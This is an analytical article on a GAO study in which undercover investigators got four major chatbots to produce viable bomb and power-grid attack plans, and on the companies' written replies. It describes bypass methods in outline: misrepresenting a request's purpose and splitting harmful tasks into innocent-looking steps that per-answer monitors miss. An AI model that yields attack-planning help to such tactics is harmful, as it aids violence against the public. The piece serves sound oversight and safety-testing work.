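# How OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI Answered the GAO's Chatbot Attack-Planning Tests

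## What the GAO tested and what it reported

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is the nonpartisan audit agency of the US Congress. In spring 2026, its investigators went undercover on the four most-used AI chatbots, ChatGPT (OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic), Gemini (Google) and Grok (SpaceXAI), and asked for help planning terrorist attacks. All four resisted at first but then produced information that the GAO judged good enough to act on. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the GAO's report on the tests, includes written comments from the four companies in its appendices. How well those comments answer the findings depends a good deal on what the investigators did and how much of it they could check.

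Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, requested the study. She wanted the GAO to describe how commercial AI tools could be used maliciously in ways that worsen national security threats and cause economic harm, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). The GAO usually reviews the work of government, and Kevin Walsh, its director of IT and cybersecurity, said in a GAO video interview that covert tests of private products were something of a departure. Hassan, who takes over the Senate Homeland Security Committee in January, plans an early hearing on AI risks.

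*Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) dates the audit from December 2025 to October 2026. According to the GAO's web page for *Artificial Intelligence*, the report was published on October 16, 2026 and released to the public on November 18. The GAO gives only the season of the tests, while *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (ABC News, 2026) puts the assignment of platforms to scenarios in April. The agency chose the platforms by their usage as of April, so testing is very unlikely to have begun earlier. The results were roughly five to seven months old when the public first read them.

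### Platform, model version, safeguard

Google and OpenAI both answered that the GAO had tested older models, so it matters what exactly the investigators were using.

A platform is the product a person uses (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok). It consists of a model, which generates the text, and the protections the company has placed around it. A model version is the particular trained system a platform runs at a given date and subscription level. A free user and a paying user of the same platform may be using different model versions on the same day. The company may also move either user to a new version without any action on their part.

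A safeguard is any measure a company takes to stop misuse. The GAO says its prompts triggered three: denial of a request, removal of information and suspension of an account. Some safeguards are built into the model, which the developer trains to decline certain requests. Others are separate software, such as a classifier, which scans requests or answers for forbidden content and can block them. The GAO also distinguished between built-in and separate safeguards in a short explainer on the malicious use of generative AI, where it reported the view of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and others that no AI system can be fully secure. Layered protection means using several safeguards together, so that the others may still stop misuse if one fails. A safeguard bypass, often called a jailbreak, means getting a platform to give help that its safeguards should withhold.

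A company can replace the model version or tighten the classifier independently, and either change may alter what a user can extract. The investigators used consumer accounts, so they tested each platform with the model version and safeguards it had on certain days in spring, although FedScoop describes the study as four tests, one for each "model". Only a retest on the model versions and safeguards now in use could settle whether the same approach still works. Readers cannot look up which versions were tested because the GAO redacted model information from the report to prevent misuse, ABC News reports.

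### How the investigators ran the tests

After discussions with experts, the GAO chose one scenario for each of the two concerns in Hassan's request. The national security scenario was a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and the other was an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. The GAO randomly assigned two of the four platforms to each scenario, labeled the platforms A to D, and tested each one once. The developers did not know the tests were taking place.

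Markus Brinsa, a company founder who writes about chatbot failures, reports in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (2026) that the investigators used individual subscriber accounts and invented personas who looked like ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) also describes them as posing as ordinary users, but *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes them as posing as would-be attackers. Both descriptions can be right, since the investigators made unusual requests from ordinary-looking accounts.

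The investigators first used the free versions. Brinsa writes that they later bought subscriptions to SuperGrok, Claude Pro and Google AI Pro, which allow heavier use, but mentions no paid plan for ChatGPT. Because the model version can depend on the subscription, a single test may have run on more than one version. That would make it harder for a company to say exactly which of its systems failed.

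The investigators would end a test as soon as a platform produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any. The times the GAO reported are therefore times to a first success, and give little indication of how much more a user could have got by continuing. "Potentially feasible" is also a lower standard than the one the GAO applied later, when it judged whether the information was viable.

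Brinsa's account matches the GAO's published summary on every point that both cover, namely the usage data from April, the random assignment, the letters and the time each platform took. This is some reason to trust the rest of the account, though Brinsa is the only source for the paid plans and the stopping rule.

According to Brinsa, the investigators began with prewritten prompts from NIST, the nonprofit research organization MITRE and academic studies, but these did not get past the safeguards on any of the four platforms. The investigators then improvised and got through with what the GAO calls "common safeguard-bypassing techniques". The agency did not publish the techniques or the prompts.

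The investigators who played novices already had a stock of test prompts from the research literature. The study is therefore good evidence that a determined person with an ordinary account could get past the chatbots' safeguards in spring 2026, but weaker evidence of how a real novice would have fared or how long that person would have needed.

### What the platforms produced

The GAO obtained a plan from each platform in under 12 hours, less than half the time the stopping rule allowed. The table shows the results but omits the details of the plans.

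| | Platform A | Platform B | Platform C | Platform D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Homemade bomb | Homemade bomb | Electrical grid (drone) | Electrical grid (firearms) |
| Specific location in the plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Timing in the plan | Exact date and time | Exact date and time | None | Season of the year |
| Safeguards triggered | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguards bypassed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

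The GAO lists one plan to attack the grid with a drone and one with firearms, and Mascaro describes them the same way. FedScoop mistakenly reports two drone plans.

The press has reported the 12-hour figure more widely than any other, but the GAO qualified it. The time to get results could vary for many reasons, including the topic and the user's experience. The GAO also acknowledged that the information "wasn't new". In its view, the platforms added speed by turning existing information into viable plans within hours, instead of the weeks or months the work would otherwise take. This is plausible, and it is probably the study's most important claim for anyone who wants to know how much danger the platforms add, but the four tests did not measure it. All four used a chatbot, and nobody gave a comparable person the same task with a search engine and a library, so "weeks or months" is the agency's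 estimate.

The row on triggered safeguards shows whether each platform denied requests, removed information or suspended the account. A yes can mean any of the three, and they differ a great deal in what they prevent. A refusal comes before the user has the information, while a suspension may come too late. Brinsa reports that one company suspended the covert account after testing had ended, and that two others deleted parts of the chat history the day after testing. The GAO could not tell whether those deletions were safeguards or errors. By then the investigators already had what they had asked for, so these actions did not keep the plan from them. A late suspension could still help a company that wants to catch a real attacker, because it shows that somebody or something had noticed the activity.

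FedScoop reports that Walsh said in the interview that the results are evidence that companies are running products they do not fully control. This seems a fair reading for the model versions and safeguards of that spring, since every platform gave help that its company had decided it should not give.

### How the GAO checked the plans

The GAO described what it obtained as "viable", meaning that a person "would likely be able to carry out the actions", according to the definition Lichtenberg quotes. This is narrower than the headlines suggest because it doesn't cover whether the attack would succeed. Brinsa points out that success also depends on the weather, the traffic and the police.

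The agency used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to decide whether the plans met this standard. The experts included a bomb squad commander at a major metropolitan area's fire department, according to ABC News, and a director responsible for operational continuity at an association of electric companies, according to Brinsa. Investigators also visited locations the platforms had suggested, photographed suggested materials on sale, and checked whether buying them would trigger any reporting requirement.

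The GAO did not build a device or attack anything. It could not verify every step, for reasons of safety and time, and it worked out with its experts which parts of the plans it could safely validate. This was the only responsible approach, but it leaves the evidence uneven. The best-supported parts of the finding are those that are harmless to check, such as whether a place exists or a shop stocks an item. The GAO did not test whether a bomb would go off and relied on expert judgment instead. According to FedScoop, Walsh said the experts confirmed that the suggested explosives would detonate and that the attack on the grid would have an effect. A bomb squad commander is about as well placed to judge as anyone, but this is still an opinion on a written plan, and outsiders cannot examine it because the plans are, rightly, secret.

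The investigators found errors when they checked the plans. A map from one platform had roads in the wrong places. At another site, Mascaro writes, they found high walls that would have made the targets hard to see. These errors offer limited comfort, because the investigators found them by going to look, and an attacker could do the same. Nobody knows how many more errors there are in the parts of the plans that went unchecked.

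The GAO's strongest statement is that, had its staff been malicious actors and carried out the plans, they "could have caused grave harm" to the country's security and economy. Read strictly, this claims only that grave harm was possible, which the evidence supports. The GAO was more careful with its more specific finding about concealment and the size of the device. In the passage that ABC News quotes, it says that "at minimum" one platform gave enough information to help someone avoid detection and produce a very large bomb. The GAO therefore did not commit to the same conclusion about both bomb plans.

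### Why the results do not rank the companies

The GAO has not published which letter stands for which company's platform. Readers know only that the letters were assigned at random, so each company has an even chance that its platform was one of the two that produced a bomb plan. Any claim that "Claude planned the bombing" or "Grok chose the drone" is therefore a guess.

Even if the key to the platforms' identities leaked, it would not help much in comparing them. The investigators tested platforms A and B only on the bomb scenario and C and D only on the grid scenario. If A's plan was more complete than C's, the study cannot show whether the platform or the scenario was the reason. Comparing platforms within a scenario is also difficult because each was tested only once, and no two faced the same questions. After the stock prompts failed, the investigators wrote new ones in response to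 each platform's answers. These systems can also give different answers to the same prompt, so a second run on the same platform might have taken twice as long or failed. Lichtenberg reports that Walsh conceded the testing does not represent "a statistically significant sample".

The small sample mainly limits conclusions about individual platforms. One success shows that a bypass was possible but gives very little evidence of how often an attempt would work. The four results together are a bit more informative. If attempts like the GAO's succeeded only one time in three, independently of each other, all four would succeed in about one of every 81 sets of four attempts. It is therefore hard to believe that the investigators were merely lucky on all four platforms, although one platform could still have been much harder to bypass than the rest and failed by chance.

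The GAO made no recommendations. It interviewed officials from all four companies and, according to ABC News, shared its findings with them on request, so each company should know more about its own test than outside readers do. Anthropic still replied that it could not verify the findings, and it objected to parts of the design. The companies' written comments are in appendices II to V of the GAO report. Anthropic's appendix is six pages long, OpenAI's four, Google's three and SpaceXAI's one.

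## The answer that the GAO tested older models

The four companies gave different answers in their letters to the GAO. The table gives the main point of each letter, as the press reported it.

| Company | Main point of its letter |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | A determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, but Anthropic cannot verify the GAO's findings |
| Google | The GAO tested earlier models, and Google continues to improve them |
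| OpenAI | Three of the 325 ChatGPT responses that OpenAI reviewed fell short of its current policy |
| SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI works to improve safety with each model release |

The companies wrote these letters before the findings were public, for a report dated October 16. Any improvement they mention therefore dates from mid-October at the latest, so their answer cannot cover later products such as Google's Gemini 4 Neon. A headline dated November 20, listed beside Radar Digital's *GAO* (2026), announces that model's launch.

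### What Google and SpaceXAI wrote

Press accounts quote very little of either letter. According to Mascaro, Google said the GAO's testing "occurred on earlier models", but that wording is the reporter's paraphrase. The only words quoted from Google are "we continue to improve our models".

The paraphrase doesn't make clear what "earlier" means. Google may have meant models that were current in spring and that it has since replaced, or models that it had already replaced by spring but still offered to some users. The first reading is more natural, since the investigators used ordinary accounts on one of the most popular platforms in the country. On the second reading, Google would have been serving the public a model version it knew was not its best.

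SpaceXAI said it "continues to work diligently" to improve safety with each release, which implies that later versions of Grok should be safer but does not dismiss the tested version as old. According to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026), which draws on reporting by MS NOW, SpaceXAI also noted that the GAO had used a paid US account, which the company said has a "lower risk profile" and different moderation rules.

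All four companies told the GAO that their products had improved since the tests, according to FedScoop and ABC News. Brinsa goes further and writes that every company has said the tested products are not the ones people use today. These claims differ because a company can tighten its classifier without changing the model version. The press accounts attribute the narrower claim, that the GAO had tested older models, only to Google. They report that the other three companies said only that their products are better now.

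### The case for discounting a spring test

There is a good argument for Google's answer. A chatbot company can replace a model version or a classifier for all its users overnight, and attackers can no longer use the old one if the company withdraws it. Half a year is plenty of time to do this. The GAO also shared its findings with the companies on request, so they could have aimed their changes at whatever had failed.

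On this view, the GAO described four products accurately, but by November nobody could be sure that any of them still existed in the form it had tested. Gemini's responses in April or May are therefore weak evidence of how it would respond today.

Raw Story puts the testing in May, while ABC News says the investigators assigned the platforms to scenarios in April. Both can be right if the testing came a few weeks after the assignment. The difference hardly matters for Google's argument, because either way the results were at least four months old by the date of the GAO's report.

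### Which versions the investigators used

Testing the argument properly would require knowing which model versions produced plans, when the company replaced each one, and which model replaced it. The GAO withheld the model details, so outsiders can only use release dates to rule versions out. Gemini 4 Neon, for example, was released too late for the investigators to have used it.

A list of the versions available in spring would not show which ones the GAO tested either, because free and paying users of the same platform often get different versions. Large models cost more to run, so companies commonly reserve their strongest for subscribers or switch free users to a smaller model after a few messages.

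If the investigators kept to their stopping rule and bought the subscriptions to Claude, Gemini and Grok during the tests, the decisive answers on those three platforms came after the upgrade, from whatever version paying customers had. This is an inference from Brinsa's account of the method, and the GAO has not confirmed it. If it is right, the "earlier models" answer is a little harder to defend, because paying customers are normally the people a company is least likely to give an outdated model.

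Raw Story does not explain how the moderation rules differ, but the phrase "lower risk profile" in SpaceXAI's remark about the account suggests that the company watches paying American customers less closely, perhaps because a payment helps to identify them. That could explain why Grok complied. But it offers little reassurance, because an attacker can also buy a subscription, as the GAO's investigators did under invented personas.

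This weakness is also unrelated to the model's age. If SpaceXAI released a new version of Grok but kept the same rules for paid accounts, paying would still give users whatever advantage it gave the investigators.

### The models were current when the GAO tested them

Google's answer affects whether the results apply today, but they still describe the safeguards in place in the spring, when the investigators ran the tests. The investigators used accounts that anyone could open, so a person planning an attack in those weeks would have met the same safeguards, and a summer update would have come too late to stop that person.

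Accepting this answer as a complete rebuttal could also let companies dismiss outside tests of this kind without looking at their findings. These tests take months to plan, check and clear for publication, so if companies replace their models every few months, nearly all of the tests will describe older versions by the time they appear.

An earlier study had a similar delay between testing and publication. CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online harm, tested ten chatbots in November and December 2025 and published their results in March 2026. That delay of three to four months was shorter than the GAO's but still long enough for a company to change its product. The GAO began its own tests within about three months of that publication, so the companies had a recent public warning about chatbots and violence. The two studies can't be used to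 measure change over that period, because the GAO tested only four chatbots and used its own scenarios and standard of viability.

### Why a newer model need not be safer

The GAO's own tests contain some evidence in Google's favor. The investigators first tried prewritten prompts, which failed on all four platforms. Researchers usually publish such prompts because they have worked on some model, so their failure in spring suggests that companies learn to block known attacks. The companies have probably learned something from the GAO's attacks too.

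But every platform failed once the investigators improvised. Blocking the published prompts had not protected the platforms against variations that a person could devise during a conversation. A later model could likewise refuse everything that worked in spring and still fail when someone tries something slightly different.

Kevin Walsh of the GAO thinks the difficulty lies in the technology. Chatbots are built to be helpful, he told the agency's interviewer, and working out "the morals or the cause behind the question is currently beyond this technology", as FedScoop quotes him. Taken literally, this is too strong, because all four platforms refused at first and so must have picked up some signs of a harmful purpose. His claim is easier to defend if he means that a chatbot cannot reliably check what a user tells it. Anthropic said much the same in its letter, conceding that a determined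 tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, and it did not limit that concession to last spring's model versions.

A newer model may also do more harm when its safeguards fail. In the GAO's view, the platforms' contribution was to assemble existing information faster. Customers pay largely for that ability, and developers try to improve it with each new model. If a newer model's safeguards failed as often as before, each failure could give an attacker a better plan. To lower the overall danger, improvements in the safeguards have to more than offset the gain in ability. A later release date doesn't show whether a particular product's safeguards have improved that much.

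### The GAO's reply and what a retest would have to show

The GAO accepted that companies will keep refining their safeguards. But in the passage Mascaro quotes, it concluded that "in its current state, this technology can potentially be dangerous" and that its misuse is a growing risk. Walsh told reporters almost the same thing, right after mentioning the companies' assurances that they are concerned about the problem and researching it.

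The GAO's use of the present tense also has a weakness. The agency wrote "current state" in October based on tests from the spring, and it has reported no later tests, so neither it nor readers of Google's response know how the platforms would have responded in October. The GAO did qualify its claim with "potentially." And because four separately built platforms all failed against common techniques, it is reasonable to expect that some of the weakness would survive a few months of updates. That is still an expectation, and it would be wrong to read the GAO's sentence as a finding that the present version of any one platform is unsafe.

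Only a retest could show whether these expectations are correct. Reusing the prompts that succeeded in the spring would prove little, because a company that has seen them can block them individually. The testers would need to improvise as the GAO's investigators did, adapting their prompts to each platform's responses. They would also need to use both free and paid accounts and record the model version each time.

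They would also need many attempts. Suppose the GAO repeated its exercise, with one attempt on each of the four platforms, after the companies had cut the chance of success to one in two. That would be a real improvement on the spring, when every attempt worked. Yet the chance that at least one attempt would succeed would still be 15 in 16, and news outlets would probably report that chatbots still plan attacks.

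Showing that a platform has become hard to bypass takes far more work. To be 95 percent confident that attempts succeed less than one time in ten, testers would need 29 failed attempts in a row, assuming the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. At the GAO's limit of 24 working hours per attempt, this would take one investigator 87 eight-hour days, or about four months. By then the company might well have changed the model version again.

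The companies are better placed than the GAO to do this. They told the agency that they continually test their systems, according to ABC News. They also know which model version each account is running, and they can test a new version before releasing it. A company that responds to a finding by citing its newer model could run the same kind of exercise on that model with outside testers and publish how often the testers succeeded. It could leave out the prompts and the plans, as the GAO did.

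## OpenAI's answer: three failures in 325 responses

Brinsa reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and told the GAO in a letter that three fell short of the company's current policy expectations. Brinsa is paraphrasing, so the letter may qualify the figure. Mascaro quotes another line, in which OpenAI welcomed the chance to respond to the findings "as well as the work that remains".

In a separate statement to ABC News, which Lichtenberg quotes, OpenAI said that the testing "took place months ago on an older version of ChatGPT". Google made the same argument. OpenAI used the count of three failures in 325 responses, by contrast, to defend the safeguards as they stood in spring.

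The 325 responses are presumably everything ChatGPT wrote to the investigators. If it wrote them all in the reported time of under 12 hours, the investigators received an answer about every two minutes and were much more persistent than most users.

### What "current" policy implies

OpenAI wrote its letter months after the test, so "current" policy presumably means the rules of autumn 2026, while ChatGPT gave its answers under the rules of spring. If OpenAI tightened its rules in between, some of the three answers may have been acceptable when ChatGPT gave them. If it relaxed any rules, the count may leave out answers that broke them in spring. Either way, the count doesn't measure how often ChatGPT broke the rules that applied at the time.

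It matters more whether those three answers contained the plan. If they supplied all the dangerous parts, then OpenAI's policy was adequate and ChatGPT failed to follow it three times, so the company needs better enforcement. But if a good part of the plan came from the other 322 answers, ChatGPT could follow the policy perfectly and still help an attacker, and OpenAI would have to change the policy or how it applies it.

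The count is compatible with both possibilities. OpenAI and the GAO could find out which is right without publishing anything, by deleting the three answers from the transcript and asking the GAO's experts whether the rest still amounts to a viable plan.

### The case for the safeguards

By OpenAI's count, 322 of 325 answers met its standard, or 99.1 percent. The investigators were trying to make ChatGPT fail, so it probably fails much less often in ordinary use. The prompts they took from the research literature had not worked. A company can't simply make its chatbot refuse more, because that would turn away people with legitimate questions about chemistry, public events or the power supply. On this view, ChatGPT's safeguards held up well under an unusually determined attack, and the three lapses show where to improve them.

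The figure also looks good beside the results that CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) published in March 2026. Their test scored chatbots by the answer as well. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that eight of the ten platforms helped would-be attackers in more than half of their responses. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time, so ChatGPT must have been among the eight.

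The two figures can't show that ChatGPT improved, because the CCDH used its own definition of help and OpenAI graded its own product against its own policy. The size of the gap suggests that such scores depend heavily on who decides what counts as a failure. Outsiders can't redo OpenAI's grading because neither the company nor the GAO has published the answers.

Stricter grading might not change the impression much. With 16 failures, more than five times as many, OpenAI could still have reported that 95 percent of the answers passed.

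The percentage also means less than it seems to, because the investigators stopped at their first success and had little opportunity to collect further failures. If a locksmith tries one key after another and the 325th opens the door, the lock has resisted 99.7 percent of the keys, but the door is still open. Similarly, OpenAI's 99 percent is better evidence of how much effort the investigators needed, which took less than 12 hours, than of how safe ChatGPT was.

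### Another company's breakdown into thirds

Kevin Walsh of the GAO described a similar defense in the agency's video interview. According to FedScoop, he said the GAO had discussed more than 300 of its prompts with one of the companies. The company's representatives said that about a third had led to benign answers, a third to refusals and a third to redirections, where the model steered the user toward something less harmful.

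Walsh did not name the company. "More than 300" is close to OpenAI's 325, but FedScoop does not connect the two figures, and the investigators may well have sent a similar number of prompts to another platform.

The three thirds the company reported account for all the responses, which leaves none that helped with an attack. But the GAO obtained a plan from every platform, so the company must have been rounding. Thirds are too coarse to show a handful of harmful answers out of 300.

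Walsh said the breakdown was "almost showing off their safeguards", but it did not persuade him. "We got the nefarious information that we were after," he said, and he concluded that the safeguards had not worked in this case. He judges safeguards by what the user has at the end, so even many good refusals cannot make up for one answer that completes the plan.

The refusals may even count against OpenAI. If all of these prompts went to its platform, the model refused the investigators about a hundred times, and they could still keep asking. A pharmacist who had refused the same customer a hundred times in a day would be wary of the next request. Scoring each answer separately counts every refusal as a success, but together the refusals were also a warning about the account. The company either missed that warning or acted on it too late to keep the plan from the investigators.

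### What a 1 percent failure rate means over a long conversation

Three failures in 325 answers is a rate of 0.92 percent. If every answer had that same chance of failing, regardless of the others, a user who received 325 answers in a conversation would have about a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure (1 − 0.9908^325).

The chance of at least one failure would be lower in shorter conversations, at about 17 percent over 20 answers and 50 percent over 75. A low failure rate per answer can therefore be poor protection against someone who keeps asking questions. To bring the risk over 325 answers down to 5 percent, OpenAI would need a failure rate of about one in 6,300, almost sixty times lower than the one it reported.

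However, the 95 percent is not a forecast, because answers in a conversation are not independent. Each answer depends partly on the earlier conversation, so an early lapse can make later ones more likely. Users also adapt, following up on a partly useful answer or trying another approach after a refusal. The risk also varies greatly between questions. A question about opening hours has almost no chance of producing a failure, and a few questions account for nearly all the risk.

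These departures from independence can raise or lower the risk. If failures tend to come in bunches, more conversations will contain none. If they always came in threes at the same overall rate, the chance of at least one failure in 325 answers would be about 63 percent instead of 95. But an attacker who got one failure would get at least three, which is worse if the attack requires several pieces of information. A skilled user who learns from each refusal would also raise the risk. Nobody can work out the true figure from OpenAI's count, which probably comes from a single test.

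### How acceptable answers can add up to a plan

Counting failed answers can miss harm, because answers that pass individually can still contribute to an attack plan. A plan consists of many facts and decisions, most of them unremarkable on their own. The GAO's results cover location and timing as well as method, and people often ask about places and dates for ordinary reasons. A reviewer who sees one such question has no good reason to object to the answer, but may recognize at once what the user is doing after seeing all the questions in order, including the refused requests.

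Governments have long had this problem with secrets. US rules let officials classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something that none of them reveals alone.

Yueh-Han, Joshi and colleagues (2025) studied the same weakness in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*. They divided harmful tasks into innocent-looking steps and tried them on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, succeeding 87 percent of the time on average. Their explanation is that safety training teaches a model to look for harm in the current request, and much less to consider where a series of requests is heading. GPT-4o is an old model, so the percentage is weak evidence about ChatGPT in 2026. Their explanation is more likely to still apply, because it concerns what the safeguard examines.

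Nobody outside the GAO and the companies knows whether this happened in the ChatGPT test, since the agency withheld its techniques. Brinsa thinks OpenAI's numbers show the pattern, because almost every answer passes when graded alone, yet the GAO found the information as a whole viable. That suggests Brinsa may be right, but the three failed answers could also have contained all the important information.

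### What judging a whole conversation would require

To judge whole conversations, a company has to track what the user has already learned and, before sending each new answer, assess what the user could do with everything so far. Yueh-Han and colleagues built such a monitor, a separate small model that read each step together with the previous ones, and it stopped 93 percent of their attacks. So the approach can work, at least against attacks the researchers had designed themselves.

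The company also needs a different standard. It can apply a rule about forbidden content to a single paragraph, but judging whether someone could now carry out the plan means considering all the information together, and often requires a specialist. The GAO asked its experts roughly that question after the tests. A platform would have to answer it automatically, within seconds.

There would be false alarms, because a thriller writer, a hotel's security manager and an engineer at a power company might all ask a series of questions that resembles an attacker's. The GAO says in its explainer on malicious use that generative AI cannot easily distinguish harmless requests from malicious ones. A longer record helps because it contains more evidence of what the user wants, but it also gives an innocent person more chances to look suspicious. The company would have to decide how many innocent people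 it is willing to interrupt.

A user can also start a new conversation. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*, examined attackers who split a task into many small, separate queries that each look harmless. They recommend safeguards that take a user's earlier queries into account. These safeguards reduce privacy because companies must keep and analyze more of everyone's history, and they still fail against someone who uses several accounts or divides the work among several companies' chatbots.

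The problem is likely to grow as chatbots do more of the work themselves. The GAO has warned that generative AI, combined with systems that can make and adjust plans on their own, could help carry out complex, open-ended malicious instructions. One request can then set off a long series of steps, and a score for the final message would cover very little of what the system had done.

OpenAI's letter would be more useful if it reported the share of determined attempts that ended with a viable plan and how long each attempt took. The GAO's test of ChatGPT does measure success by attempt, but it consists of one attempt, which succeeded, and that is too little to estimate a rate.

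### What the chatbots added to public information

The companies also questioned how much harm the answers could do. According to Raw Story, they argued that the GAO had no control group to show whether a search engine would have turned up the same material. Raw Story does not attribute the objection to a specific company.

The GAO had already conceded that the information "wasn't new" and said the platforms assembled it faster. If that is right, the harm would come mainly from selecting and combining public facts. A reviewer who checks each answer for dangerous facts could miss that harm, which would weaken any defense based on single answers.

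The missing control group does not affect the finding that the safeguards failed. OpenAI set a policy on what ChatGPT should withhold, and by OpenAI's own count, ChatGPT violated it three times. That would be true even if all the information it gave were already public. The lack of a control group does weaken the claim that the work would otherwise take weeks or months, which is only the agency's estimate.

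The estimate of "weeks or months" is also broad. Two weeks of full-time work is 80 hours, nearly seven times the 12-hour limit that all four platforms beat, and three months is about 520 hours, more than 40 times the limit. The estimate and the platforms' times may not cover the same work. The GAO stopped timing when the platform produced the information, before the investigators had checked it. Someone working from books and websites would probably have caught some errors along the way, so part of the "weeks or months" may be checking that a chatbot user still has to do.

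Even so, the GAO is probably right that the platforms saved time, and this matters even if they revealed nothing secret. A search engine returns documents, but the reader has to judge which are correct, notice what is missing and work out how the information fits together, which is hardest for people without training. The GAO says generative AI empowers less-skilled people by filling gaps in their knowledge. A person who needs months to plan an attack may also lose interest, or tell someone, before the plan is ready.

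Real cases show that violent people turn to chatbots, but not how much chatbots help them. According to ABC News, authorities say gunmen used AI to plan mass shootings in Florida and Canada, but these cases don't show what the gunmen would have managed without it. One leading AI company disclosed in September that users in Yemen had tried to build missiles with its model and failed.

An experiment could measure the difference. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes one that the company ran on another danger. It gave tasks to 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. Some could use only the internet, and the others could also use GPT-4, then the company's best model. Those with GPT-4 did slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Models have improved so much since then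 that the result is no guide to what ChatGPT adds today, but the experiment shows that OpenAI knows how to run the comparison that the GAO's study lacked.

For the GAO's scenarios, the testers would randomly assign people to work with or without a chatbot, give both groups the same number of hours, and have experts judge the plans without knowing which group wrote them. The group without a chatbot would need a search tool that doesn't show AI-written summaries, which many search engines now put above their results. The testers would also have to keep the plans as secret as the GAO kept its own.

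A first version could be small. Suppose eight people took part, four with chatbots and four with only a search engine, and all four with chatbots produced a viable plan within 12 hours while the other four failed. If chatbots made no difference, the chance that all four successes would come from the chatbot group is one in 70. If two or three of the people with only a search engine also finished in time, the GAO's "weeks or months" would be very hard to defend.

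## Anthropic's answer: no single safeguard holds, and the test has limits

Anthropic's six-page letter is the longest of the four, but press reports quote only a few sentences of it. In the passage Mascaro reports, the company accepts that a persistent tester can extract harmful content from an AI system by giving a false reason for the request, and adds that "we take the finding seriously". It then says it cannot verify the GAO's findings.

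These two statements are compatible because the concession is about AI systems in general. Anthropic can accept that someone could persuade Claude to help with an attack and still doubt that Claude gave the GAO's investigators a viable plan.

The concession is also less damaging to Anthropic than it seems. The company "designs safeguards on the assumption that any single protection can be defeated", according to the letter as FedScoop quotes it. A company that expects each of its safeguards to fail sometimes can admit a bypass without admitting that its protection as a whole failed. But the GAO reported that its investigators obtained a plan from every platform, which goes beyond the defeat of one safeguard.

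### The objection to comparing the models

Anthropic also disputed the comparison between the models, FedScoop reports. The GAO did not rank the platforms, but it put them side by side in one table with "yes" in nearly every cell, so a reader could easily conclude that all four are about equally weak. The design of the tests supports Anthropic's objection, whatever reasons the company gave.

The GAO split the platforms between two scenarios at random, so the odds are two to one that any two platforms, such as Claude and ChatGPT, faced different scenarios. A question about explosives may set off a filter that a question about the power grid does not, so two platforms with equally good safeguards could have given quite different results.

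A single run per platform also provides very little evidence of how often each one fails. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, one success in one attempt rules out only success rates below 5 percent, so the true rate for Claude, and for every other platform, could have been anywhere between 5 and 100 percent.

A proper comparison would require many more attempts. Suppose one platform's safeguards fail against half of determined attempts and another's fail against nine in ten. Testers would need roughly 20 attempts on each platform, all using the same scenario, for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Testing four platforms would take roughly 80 attempts per scenario, and the GAO made four in total.

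The GAO does not claim otherwise. *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans. The Coverage Split Over the Word "Failed"* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026), a machine-written comparison of the news coverage, quotes Kevin Walsh as referring to "our single test of each of these companies". Anthropic's objection is therefore a good reason not to read the table as a ranking, but it is a weak answer to the GAO's finding that all four platforms could be bypassed.

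The study by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate is a better basis for comparison because it covered 18 scenarios, nine set in the United States and nine in Ireland. The Verge Today's *Ai chatbots investigation help teens plan violence* reports that Claude was the only one of the ten chatbots that reliably discouraged would-be attackers. Claude refused in 68 percent of its responses and Snapchat's My AI in 54 percent, according to an article on the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC's website. Perplexity helped in 100 percent of its responses and Meta AI in 97 percent.

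Gaps that wide suggest that chatbots differ a good deal, which a table full of "yes" would hide. Anthropic could fairly cite them to make that point, but they don't show that Claude did better than the others in the GAO's tests. The researchers in the earlier study posed as teenagers who showed clear signs of distress, whereas the weakness Anthropic concedes involves users who misrepresent what they want. A model that is good at noticing a troubled teenager may still fail to see through a false explanation. Even in the earlier study, every chatbot gave usable information at least some of the time.

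The GAO's decision to hide the platforms' identities also protects the company whose platform produced the most complete plan and denies credit to the one whose platform resisted best. Anthropic may be either company, or neither.

### What Anthropic could have checked

To verify the finding about Claude, Anthropic would have to establish that the conversation took place, that Claude wrote what the GAO says it wrote, and that a person could act on the result. Anthropic could probably settle the first two points from its own records, if it knew which account to look for and still had the data. It would be harder to check whether the plan was viable, as it was for the GAO.

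The GAO's public report gives Anthropic few details to work with. It doesn't identify the platforms or model versions, and it leaves out the prompts and the specific "recipes" for the attacks. Walsh gave safety as the reason, according to FedScoop.

This is a very good reason not to publish the plans, but a poor reason to keep the Claude conversation from Anthropic, whose system wrote half of it. The GAO seems to have recognized this, since ABC News reports that it shared its findings with the companies "upon request".

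That phrase does not make clear whether Anthropic asked for the findings or what it would have received. "Findings" could mean a full transcript, a summary, or only the letter that stood for Claude in the table. If Anthropic had only a summary, its statement that it could not verify the findings was accurate. If it had the transcript and could match it to its own records, the statement would be hard to defend with respect to Claude's words, although Anthropic might still have been unable to confirm that the plan would work. Because it is unclear what Anthropic received, its statement is not evidence that the GAO refused to cooperate or that Anthropic failed to ask.

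Walsh described a discussion in which the GAO and at least one company went over individual prompts, but the four companies may not all have received the same material.

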